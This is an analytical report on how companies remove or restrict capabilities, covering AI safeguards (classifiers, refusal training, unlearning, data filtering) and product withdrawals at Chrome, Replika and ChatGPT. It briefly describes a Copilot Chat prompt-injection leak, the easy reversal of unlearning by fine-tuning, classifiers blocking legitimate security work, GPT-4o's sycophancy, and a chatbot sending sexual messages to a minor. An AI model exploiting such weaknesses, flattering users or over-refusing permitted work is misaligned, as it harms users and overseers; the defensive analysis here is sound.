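In 2024, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat, an assistant in a code editor, from displaying images from untrusted web domains. Willison recorded the change at the time in *GitHub Copilot Chat* and listed five other products that had shown the same weakness, including ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM.

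In June 2025 a researcher at the security company Legit Security found another leak, this time in Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub. GitHub responded by turning off image display in Copilot Chat completely, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* dates the change to 14 August, at most eleven weeks after the discovery.

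The 2024 change restricted the capability and depended on GitHub knowing which domains were safe, while the 2025 change removed it and so needed no list of safe domains. Users lost little in the removal, since a coding assistant deals mostly in text and they could still ask questions and receive code. Users of a product that helps people choose furniture would lose much more from the same change.

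Turning off images closes one way for data to leak, but hidden text can still influence the assistant's answers. In a coding tool, it might lead the assistant to recommend unsafe code. A company that removes a feature like this still has to look for other functions that contact outside servers.

### Classifiers and verified access

When the answer itself could do harm, a company can put a classifier between the model and the user. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and anything it flags goes to a second model, which checks the request and the answer. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request then goes to Opus 4.8 by default, so the customer usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

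Classifiers let Anthropic block some security tasks while allowing closely related ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the classifiers let users look for security flaws in source code but block penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Some of the blocked work is legitimate. Penetration testers, for example, attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do.

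How much harmless work a classifier blocks depends on how strictly the company sets it. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 classifiers to interrupt requests about 85% less often than those on the more capable Claude Fable 5, which it had made deliberately cautious at launch, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Some interruptions may still puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. An innocent question can therefore trigger the fallback because of a document that came with it.

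A company can change classifiers quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the main model. However, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that classifiers restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying ability intact, so a request that gets past the classifier reaches the full model. Classifiers also work only while the company runs the model, since anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

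A company can restore some of the lost use by giving particular people more access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved businesses and researchers a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions. Anthropic has also applied this idea to a whole model. Axios reported that Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

Verified access lets a company give penetration testers a risky capability without also offering it to criminals, as long as the testers can prove who they are. Independent researchers and students may find that harder than large firms do. The company can revoke access immediately if an approved user misbehaves, but that user has the full capability until then, so the protection depends on how well the company vets users.

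### Refusals and tasks left out of training

A company can also train the model to decline certain requests by showing it examples of refusals. This avoids the need for a separate system to check each request, but changing the behaviour takes another round of training and testing. The underlying knowledge also remains in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make safety training permanent and reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid them.

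Training a model to refuse questions on one topic can also make it refuse harmless questions on others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained several models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model trained on data with whole documents about medicine removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A model trained on data with only the medical words and phrases removed refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals.

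Another approach is to avoid teaching the skill. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model became much better at them anyway. In a test on open-source software, it found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding on 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

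In Opus 5's system card, Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to general improvement. This is plausible, since finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug, and a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at finding both. The gap in writing attacks may be partly due to the missing training, but nobody can say how much without a second Opus 5 that had the training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that Anthropic had tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to reduce its security abilities in particular. Anthropic still released that model with safeguards that blocked high-risk requests.

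### Unlearning

Unlearning is extra training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the text concerns the unwanted subject, while keeping the activity on other text unchanged. Applying it costs a company far less than training a new model.

To test how well the removal lasts, researchers count how many tokens of further training on the subject the altered model needs to match an ordinary model trained on all the data. A higher count means the removal is more durable.

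Unlearning does poorly by this measure. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The effect of RMU, an unlearning method, was gone after 13 million tokens, while the effect of leaving biology articles out of the training data lasted for 85 million. Rathi and Radford got a similar result with medicine in a model of 1.8 billion parameters, where their best form of filtering lasted 13 times as long as RMU.

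Training on harmless data can also undo this kind of work. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A company that lets customers adapt its model to their own documents could therefore lose the protection by accident.

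Unlearning can damage neighbouring subjects too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used RMU to remove medical knowledge from a model of about one billion parameters that had already been trained on filtered data. A model's loss rises as its predictions get worse. Filtering alone had raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 compared with an unfiltered model, and after RMU the increase was 1.13.

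A company also has to be careful about how it tests the result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) finds that the usual single-question tests may overstate how much knowledge the model has lost.

These results weaken the case for unlearning most in open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Unlearning may be more useful for a model that stays on its maker's servers and customers cannot retrain. Even there, it makes more sense as an addition to classifiers than as a replacement.

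### Filtering the data before training

Data filtering removes text on the unwanted subject before the model is trained, so the model learns little about it. In the most detailed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without documents on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with harmless questions on related topics.

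The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. Its strictest form discarded every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder form passed those documents to a classifier and put the ones it judged harmless back into the training data. Even the version that used the most computing added less than 1% to the total needed for training.

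| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. The filtered model scored about that on the harder version of the test but still well above it on ordinary multiple choice. Its general ability hardly changed.

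The filter still threw away a lot of harmless text. On test documents that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The averages in the table might miss a loss in some narrow field that none of the tests cover.

Rathi and Radford reduced this waste by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. If a news story mentions a disease in one paragraph, their method removes that paragraph's medical terms and keeps the rest. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than normal in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On medical text, the best of them matched an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth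 of the computing power, while a model filtered by document matched one trained with about one thirtieth.

Filtering also withstands further training better than other methods. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built held up through as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training.

The computing needed to reverse data filtering may not cost much, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that the need for computing would not stop a capable attacker for long, but argued that good text on the subject would be harder to get. A similar research dataset, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering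 mainly obstructs people who lack expertise, which is still useful.

The makers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 both left data on many viruses out of training. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this kind of filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins, and it worsened predictions about viral proteins more in larger models. But one family of viruses accounted for most of this effect, and reversing it in the largest model cost at most about $80 of computing time.

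Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. They trained models on filtered data, and after every 50 steps they added one step that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. The table shows how many million tokens of further training each kind of removal withstood.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering by document | The same, then RMU | Filtering by token | Filtering by document with suppression |
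|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. But it still lasted only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the text that the model originally learned from. Filtering lasted 0.1 million tokens here and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but this gap is weak evidence of which filter was better, because the studies used different subjects and different standards for deciding when the knowledge had returned.

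Filtering has two further limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. A company that connects a filtered model to the web may also have to restrict the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Skills that grow out of general ability, as security skills apparently did in Opus 5, may be hard to filter out for a similar reason.

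### Models with removable parts

Some researchers are trying to build models with a part that a company could delete. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared core, so much of what the model learns about the subject ends up in the module. Switching off the module removes most of that learning.

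One experiment used a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this remained true in further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A company could leave the virology module on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else. One training run allows every combination of modules, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each.

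The separation is incomplete. In an earlier test on children's stories, the model did as well on one removed topic as an ordinary model that had finished 61% of its training, probably because stories on any topic teach much of the same language. The researchers tested durability with only about half a million tokens of further training, and they expect more to restore part of what they removed. The related method that Shilov and colleagues tested also slowed general learning by about 6%.

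A company has to choose the subjects for both these modules and filtering before it trains the model. If it discovers a risk only after release, neither method can help with the model customers are already using. The company can instead cut off a tool or tighten a classifier while it trains a replacement.

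## Measuring who depends on the capability and what they would lose

A company that changes any part of a product needs to know who will lose something and how much. Companies usually start by counting users. When Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop NPAPI plugins, it published the share of Chrome users who had launched each popular plugin in the previous month.

| Plugin | Share of Chrome users |
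|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% |
| Google Earth and Unity | 9.1% each |
| Java | 8.9% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% |
| Facebook Video | 6% |

No other NPAPI plugin passed 5%. The figures exclude Flash because Chrome's built-in copy did not use NPAPI. Google took the figures as a sign that the web could work without NPAPI, and also used them to choose which plugins to exempt temporarily when it began blocking the rest.

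A count like this gives only a rough idea of how many people a removal could affect, because one person may appear under several plugins. At least 15% of users launched one or more of the six plugins, and the share could be as high as 56.8% if no two plugins shared a user.

The count is a much weaker measure of what each person would lose. Someone who played a Unity game every evening and someone who opened one by accident each count once. People who made calls through Google Talk could probably find another service, but a clerk whose employer had built its accounts system on Java applets could not, even if the clerk had launched Java only once that month.

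### XSLT and the usual threshold for removal

Google faced a harder case with XSLT, the document-formatting language mentioned earlier. XSLT turns a data file in a format called XML into a readable web page. For example, a blog may publish a list of its new posts as XML so that other programs can collect it. If the file points to an XSLT stylesheet, a browser shows headings and links instead of code. Scripts on a web page can also run XSLT through the browser.

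In October 2025 a Chrome engineer proposed removing XSLT. Freed (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, explains that browsers never moved past the version standardised in 1999, and that most developers had switched to JavaScript. Chrome still ran XSLT through libxslt, an ageing library written in C. C code is prone to errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can sometimes use these errors to run their own code. Nobody maintained libxslt for about six months of 2025, and attackers could reach it from any web page. Every Chrome user therefore carried the risk, including the great majority who never visited a site that needed XSLT.

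Chrome's engineers normally consider a feature safe to remove when it appears on no more than about 0.001% of page loads. Scripts used XSLT on between 0.01% and 0.1% of page loads, with an average of about 0.05%, fifty times that level. Use through the stylesheet line was low enough, at around 0.001%. Freed argued that the security gain for all users justified removing XSLT anyway.

He also had evidence that the raw count overstated the damage. Of about 220 sites he had surveyed, roughly 72% still worked with XSLT switched off. Some of them used a JavaScript library if the browser did not support XSLT. In a similar estimate, he put the share of affected sites that looked broken at 25%. Some of these had missing parts, and others showed raw data instead of a page.

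Google offered these sites a polyfill, which is added code that reproduces a removed feature by other means. Adding it usually took one line and repaired 82% of the broken sites. Most of the other 18% could not use it because of browser rules on loading files from a different site. Multiplying the figures gives an estimate of what would stay broken:

0.05% × 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.00225% of page loads

That is about one page load in 44,000, still more than twice the usual threshold. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* puts total use at about 0.02% of page loads, less than half of Freed's average.

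| Assumption | Page loads that stay broken |
|---|---|
| Use on 0.05% of page loads | 0.00225% |
| Use on 0.02% of page loads | 0.0009% |
| Use on 0.1% of page loads, the top of Freed's range | 0.0045% |
| Use on 0.05%, and no site adds the polyfill | 0.0125% |

The calculation also mixes two units. The 0.05% is a share of page loads, while the 25% and 18% are shares of sites. Multiplying them is valid only if the sites that stay broken, which are 4.5% of the sites that use XSLT, get as much traffic on average as the others. If they were obscure and received 1% of the traffic to sites that use XSLT, the answer would be 0.0005% of page loads. If one of them were a busy government service and they received 40%, it would be 0.02%. A better survey would have weighted each site by its traffic.

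Even a perfect version of the sum would treat all page loads alike, so a page missing a decoration would count the same as a page missing a form that somebody needs to claim a benefit.

### What broke when Chrome switched XSLT off

Freed set out the removal in stages.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Chrome begins to show early warnings to developers |
| 2 December 2025 | Official deprecation |
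| 10 March 2026 | Test versions of Chrome begin to switch XSLT off |
| 25 August 2026 | Exemptions open for websites and companies that apply |
| 17 November 2026 | XSLT stops working in ordinary Chrome |
| 17 August 2027 | The exemptions end |

Colleagues who reviewed the plan asked Freed to switch XSLT off in the test versions as soon as possible, because this might expose broken sites the survey had missed, and he agreed. Google later renumbered its releases, so the switch-off planned for Chrome 155 came in Chrome 158, still in November. Firefox and Safari also plan to drop XSLT. Microsoft planned to disable it in Edge in December 2026, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026).

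Early reports describe mostly cosmetic damage. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), which the outlet labels as written by AI, describes a check of the sitemaps of 50 well-known New Zealand websites six days after the switch-off. A sitemap is an XML file that lists a site's pages for search engines. Of the 36 sitemaps that could be read, nine relied on XSLT and now appeared as raw code in Chrome, including those of the national statistics agency and two banks. The sites lost no search traffic because search engines read the underlying file. Taylor's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken* (2026) advised website owners against unnecessary fixes for the same reason.

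A quarter of the readable sitemaps used XSLT, yet the stylesheet line they relied on appeared on only about 0.001% of page loads. The two figures are compatible because hardly anyone opens a sitemap in a browser. A company that counted only sites would have thought XSLT too common to remove. In this case the count of page loads gave a better idea of the harm, though a check of public sitemaps could not show what happened to pages behind a login.

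The suppliers of the affected software were late despite a year's notice. Yoast, which makes a popular add-on for the website software WordPress, removed XSLT from its sitemaps on 18 November, a day after Chrome switched it off. WordPress scheduled its own change for 8 December.

Some individual users learned of the removal even later. Pfefferle (2026), in *Wer sieht schon gerne XML?*, describes reading about it on another blog in the autumn of 2026, almost a year after Freed's announcement. He had just finished using XSLT to make every XML format he could find in WordPress readable. He had used XSLT on his own site since 2020 because it needed neither JavaScript nor extra software on the server. Chrome had shown its warnings in a developer panel, which people have little reason to open when their stylesheets already work.

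### The telecom company that surveys missed

The most detailed objection came from a supplier of network equipment. In March 2026, Kharichev wrote to Chrome's developers about routers for homes and small businesses (*Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*). These routers report their settings and faults as XML, which the browser uses XSLT to turn into usable pages. Some would stay in service for up to 15 years, and many could not be upgraded. His company had also built many internal tools the same way and had run them since 2011.

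Both of Google's measures probably undercounted these people. A survey of public websites misses pages that exist only on a home network or inside a company. Counting page loads does not help much either, because a router's owner may open its settings page only once a year, when the connection has failed. Such visits add almost nothing to the total, but each may matter a great deal to the person making it.

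Freed doubted that the damage would be as great as Kharichev feared. Chrome was keeping XML, so programs that exchanged it would work as before. The company could add the polyfill with one line in the files it could edit, and for the rest, users could install a browser extension that did the same job. A computer whose browser never updated would keep XSLT but miss security patches.

Kharichev replied that replacing XSLT with JavaScript would mean building a second interface from scratch, with new code and new security risks. Freed still wanted to know why the polyfill would not work, and they continued by email. Kharichev's objection may therefore overstate how much the company would lose. But it does identify work that Google's calculation left out. The extension repairs the router's page only if the router's owner finds out about it, and telling thousands of customers could be the largest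 part of the company's work.

Freed acknowledged that most developers who commented publicly opposed the removal. People who lose a feature have a strong reason to complain, while those who gain a little security usually don't know anything has changed. Complaints are a poor way to estimate how many people depend on a feature, but they can reveal uses nobody thought to look for.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

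AI companies can often measure use more precisely than Google could, because they run the model and receive every request. But request counts don't show how much people value the way a model behaves. If a company replaces one chatbot with another that answers every question, a tester looking for broken functions will find none. Users may still have lost a working method that took months to develop, or something that felt like a friendship.

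The best-documented case is Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users in every country, so chatbots that had joined in now changed the subject.

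For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika from January and February 2023. They used automated classifiers to label each post's mood and word lists to find particular subjects.

| Measure | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
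| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

To rule out a seasonal pattern, they made the same comparison for 2022. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by one point after the same date in 2022. The effect size was 1.84, measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large, but the data points here are whole days on a forum, which vary less than individual people do. The result is good evidence that the forum's mood changed, but it does not mean that a typical user experienced an effect that large.

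The mental health figures need similar care. The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, but from a very low base. The researchers read 100 posts on serious problems such as depression and found that 34 explicitly described the writer's own struggles or someone else's, and 32 linked them to changes in Replika. People who post on a fan forum are also likely to be more attached to the product than other users, and the removal may have drawn in the angriest users. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the forum data cannot establish cause.

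They therefore ran experiments with users of various companion apps. In one, 320 people imagined that their app had received an update. Some read that their companion behaved as before, and others read that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on average, on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
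|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Among people whose companion turned cold, the option to go back modestly reduced how much they expected to mourn (d = 0.44), but they still expected to mourn much more than people whose companion had not changed (d = 0.92). The option increased expected mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

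Another experiment, with 302 people, tested updates that improved the product. Mourning averaged 13.9 with no change, 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40.0 when it could talk to thousands more people and fall in love with many of them at once. Participants agreed that the new version was more capable, so a company that asked only about capability would have missed the increase in mourning.

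These were reactions to imagined events, and people are often bad at predicting their feelings. But together with the forum data, they make it likely that the removal itself caused distress. Replika's parent company seems to have reached the same conclusion, because in late March 2023 it let people who had joined before February return to their original chatbots, with erotic role-play restored.

A count of the people who used erotic role-play would also have missed some of those affected by its removal. Only subscribers had access to the feature, but some users of the free version also complained that their companion's personality had changed. Some customers thought the company had replaced the character they talked to, although it had set out to remove only one function.

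### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and OpenAI had not sold it as a companion. It became ChatGPT's flagship in May 2024 and stayed the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

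OpenAI (2026) later said it reversed the decision because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. It said that newer models had by then improved in both respects and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still reach a version of the model through the company's paid programming interface.

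The 0.1% figure has the same weaknesses as Google's plugin counts and some new ones. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the figure covers all of ChatGPT's users, as it appears to, it therefore includes many who could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had also made another model the default, and people tend to keep the default. The figure shows that most people had moved to other models, but it does not measure what the rest would lose.

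Two studies of #keep4o posts help fill this gap. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed personal attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others had named the model and believed that the character could not exist on GPT-5.

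Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Friendship and grief came up about equally often in both groups. This suggests that part of the anger came from how OpenAI made the change, and that letting people choose when to switch might have avoided some of it. But the evidence is a correlation between words in the same posts, so it cannot prove this.

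A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers both withdrawals. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many gave two.

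| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public interest and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Emotional attachment was the most common reason, but far from the only one. It appeared in about 15% of all the posts that could be classified, compared with Lai's 27%. The two studies defined attachment differently and covered different periods, so the gap may mean little.

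We can't tell from either study how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who choose a hashtag calling for the model's return already agree that it should come back. An average would also hide how much users' reactions varied. *The GPT-4o Shock* quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English speaker who simply found GPT-5 uneven, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that some people who lost access to a companion looked for technical fixes while others grieved or drifted away.

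OpenAI had also restricted the service, in the sense defined earlier, before it retired GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could pass messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Someone who valued GPT-4o mainly for such conversations could lose most of its benefit while still selecting it every day, and a count of selections would not show the loss.

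### Estimating distress before a withdrawal

Posts written after a withdrawal come too late to guide the decision. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for warning signs that a company could check in advance. It compiled 30 changes to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, ranging from complete shutdowns to limits on chat time. Half had a safety or regulatory motive. The paper rated each change on four risk factors, using only facts available by the time the change took effect.

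| Risk factor | What makes the risk high | Changes with high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 of 30 |
| Population vulnerability | The change directly affects a group such as children or people with health conditions | 9 of 30 |
| Communication deficit | Users get no adequate explanation beforehand | 20 of 30 |
| Transition-support deficit | Users get no practical help, such as a copy of their conversations | 22 of 30 |

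For 19 of the changes, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used automated classifiers to detect signs of distress, and a statistical model to estimate how far these departed from their earlier trend, after allowing for shifts in three unrelated forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a typical change, and grief-related language became more intense. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that sustained the relationship. Reactions were also worse when practical help was lacking.

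The sample probably makes withdrawals look more harmful than they usually are, because changes other than shutdowns and complete losses of access qualified only if they drew a documented negative reaction. The method also compares forums, and different people may post after a change than before it. Even so, a company could use the ratings to identify a withdrawal that needs more care than its usage figures suggest. A company planning to remove one romantic feature from a companion app might expect a small effect because the app would keep running. Under this scheme, the removal would score high on relational discontinuity, the factor most consistently linked to distress.

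### Attachment as a reason to withdraw a model

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that if a model wins affection by flattering its users, their attachment may be part of the harm. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that critics had called one version almost sycophantic, and OpenAI had rolled back an update in April 2025 for that reason. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff went further, calling GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning that its behaviour did not match what people should want from it, and hoping that it would soon die. In its retirement notice, however, the company cited low use and better replacements and did not mention reliance.

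*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The August 2025 protest did bring GPT-4o back. If strong attachment were enough to decide whether a model stayed, companies would have the most trouble withdrawing their most emotionally persuasive products, whether or not those products were good for anyone.

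Counts of lost use also leave out people the capability harmed. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) includes complaints from Replika users who received unwanted sexual messages. Some were minors, and one wrote that the chatbot continued after learning the user's age. These users would have benefited when erotic role-play was removed, but would not appear among the people asking for refunds.

This argument is strongest where the attachment is harmful, and the evidence that it does harm is mixed. Do and colleagues cite some studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and others in which heavy use went with more loneliness and dependence. Many supporters of GPT-4o also wanted it for the quality of its answers or for their work, which is hard to call unhealthy. Even a harmful attachment can be painful to lose, so a company that is right to end it still has reason to do so carefully.

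The disagreement affects the calculation in the earlier worked example because it determines whether ending the attachment counts as a loss or a benefit. Suppose that 10,000 people are attached to a model and that losing it would cause each of them one-time distress worth $100. That distress costs $1 million whether the attachment is good or bad for them, and they might protest equally loudly in both cases. If the attachment is good for them and worth $50 a year to each, withdrawal also costs $1.5 million in lost use over three years, for a total of $2.5 million. If the attachment instead does each of them $50 of harm a year, withdrawal prevents $1.5 million of harm over the same period, for a net gain of $0.5 million.

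To tell these cases apart, a company would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar users who kept the model. The forum studies recorded the shock of a withdrawal but ended too soon to show whether people were later better off. Do and colleagues measured distress for two weeks after each change, and De Freitas and colleagues for less than four weeks.

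## Providing a replacement before the removal

People lose less from a removal when something else can do the job. In the earlier worked example, whether removal or restriction was the better choice depended on how good the replacement was. The example also relied on the assumption that removal would end nearly all the harm, which is false if the replacement carries the same danger. A video player built into the browser can show the same film as Flash with much less access to the computer. But if a bank replaces its plugin with an installed program that has the same access, the danger remains.

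### What took over from plugins

The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation*, a guide for developers, lists a substitute for each common use of a plugin. The table adds WebAssembly, which came later, to that list.

| Job | Plugins that did it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video and sound | Flash, Silverlight, QuickTime | Media elements in HTML5, a newer version of the web's page language |
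| Adjusting video quality to the connection | Silverlight, QuickTime | Media Source Extensions |
| Playing copy-protected films | Silverlight | Encrypted Media Extensions |
| Video calls | Google Talk, Facebook Video | WebRTC |
| 3D graphics | Unity, Google Earth | WebGL |
| Running fast code, as in games | Unity, Java | Native Client, then WebAssembly |
| Contacting programs on the computer | Various | Native messaging |

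Most of these replacements are part of the browser, so the browser's maker writes the code, confines it in the sandbox and updates it automatically. This addresses the slow patching and the large number of suppliers that made plugins hard to fix. The replacements can still have flaws, as WebGL's record in Firefox showed. Copy-protected video is a partial exception, because browsers still rely on a closed decryption component, often from an outside supplier, though it does far less than Flash did.

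WebAssembly is a compact format for programs. A developer can write a game in a language such as C++ and convert it to WebAssembly, and the browser runs it at close to the speed of an ordinary program. The game gets no more access to the computer than JavaScript does. When Google announced the end of Flash in 2017, *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (Laforge, 2017) recommended WebAssembly to the makers of Flash games.

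Native messaging is different because it preserves access to the computer. eWeek's *Google Chrome Browser Adds New Native Messaging API for Developers* gives the example of a password manager that needs to share passwords with a browser extension. The user installs both, the password manager registers which extensions may contact it, and Chrome passes messages between them. The password manager still runs with all the user's permissions, but unlike a plugin, it cannot be called directly by a web page. A carelessly written extension could still pass on a malicious request.

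Some replacements were not ready when Google announced the end of NPAPI. The Chromium Blog (2013) acknowledged gaps in the web's standard technologies and offered stopgaps. One was Native Client, which ran compiled code in a sandbox but never caught on outside Chrome. By 2019 Google was retiring the version of Native Client for web pages, and Chromium's documentation describes a temporary exemption due to last until about December of that year. A studio that had moved its games to Native Client, Google's first recommendation for games, had to move them again.

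Support for the web replacements also varied between browsers. When Kinlan, who worked with web developers at Google, compared Flash's functions with their web equivalents, copy-protected video worked in all the major desktop browsers, but camera access worked only in those built on the Chrome and Firefox engines. Hardly anyone used the web's own animation system, because several browsers had been slow to support it. A developer who adopted a replacement could therefore lose users whose browsers didn't support it.

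### Why Flash use fell before the removal

In July 2017, Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reported that 17% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day, down from 80% three years earlier. Google took the decline as a sign that websites were moving to open web technologies.

Websites had several reasons to move away from Flash. Apple had never allowed it on the iPhone, so a site that wanted visitors on phones needed a version without Flash, and could then show that version to everyone. From late 2016, sites also had to ask permission before they could run Flash in Chrome, and some could respond by serving an HTML5 version they already had. Large sites' decisions also affected total Flash use, since each could change what millions of people saw every day. YouTube, for example, made HTML5 video its default in January 2015.

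Two figures three years apart are not enough to separate these causes. Monthly figures might show a sudden drop when Chrome changed its default, and a browser that kept the old default could serve as a comparison. Even then the causes would be hard to separate, because Google could not practically make Flash inconvenient until most sites had an alternative.

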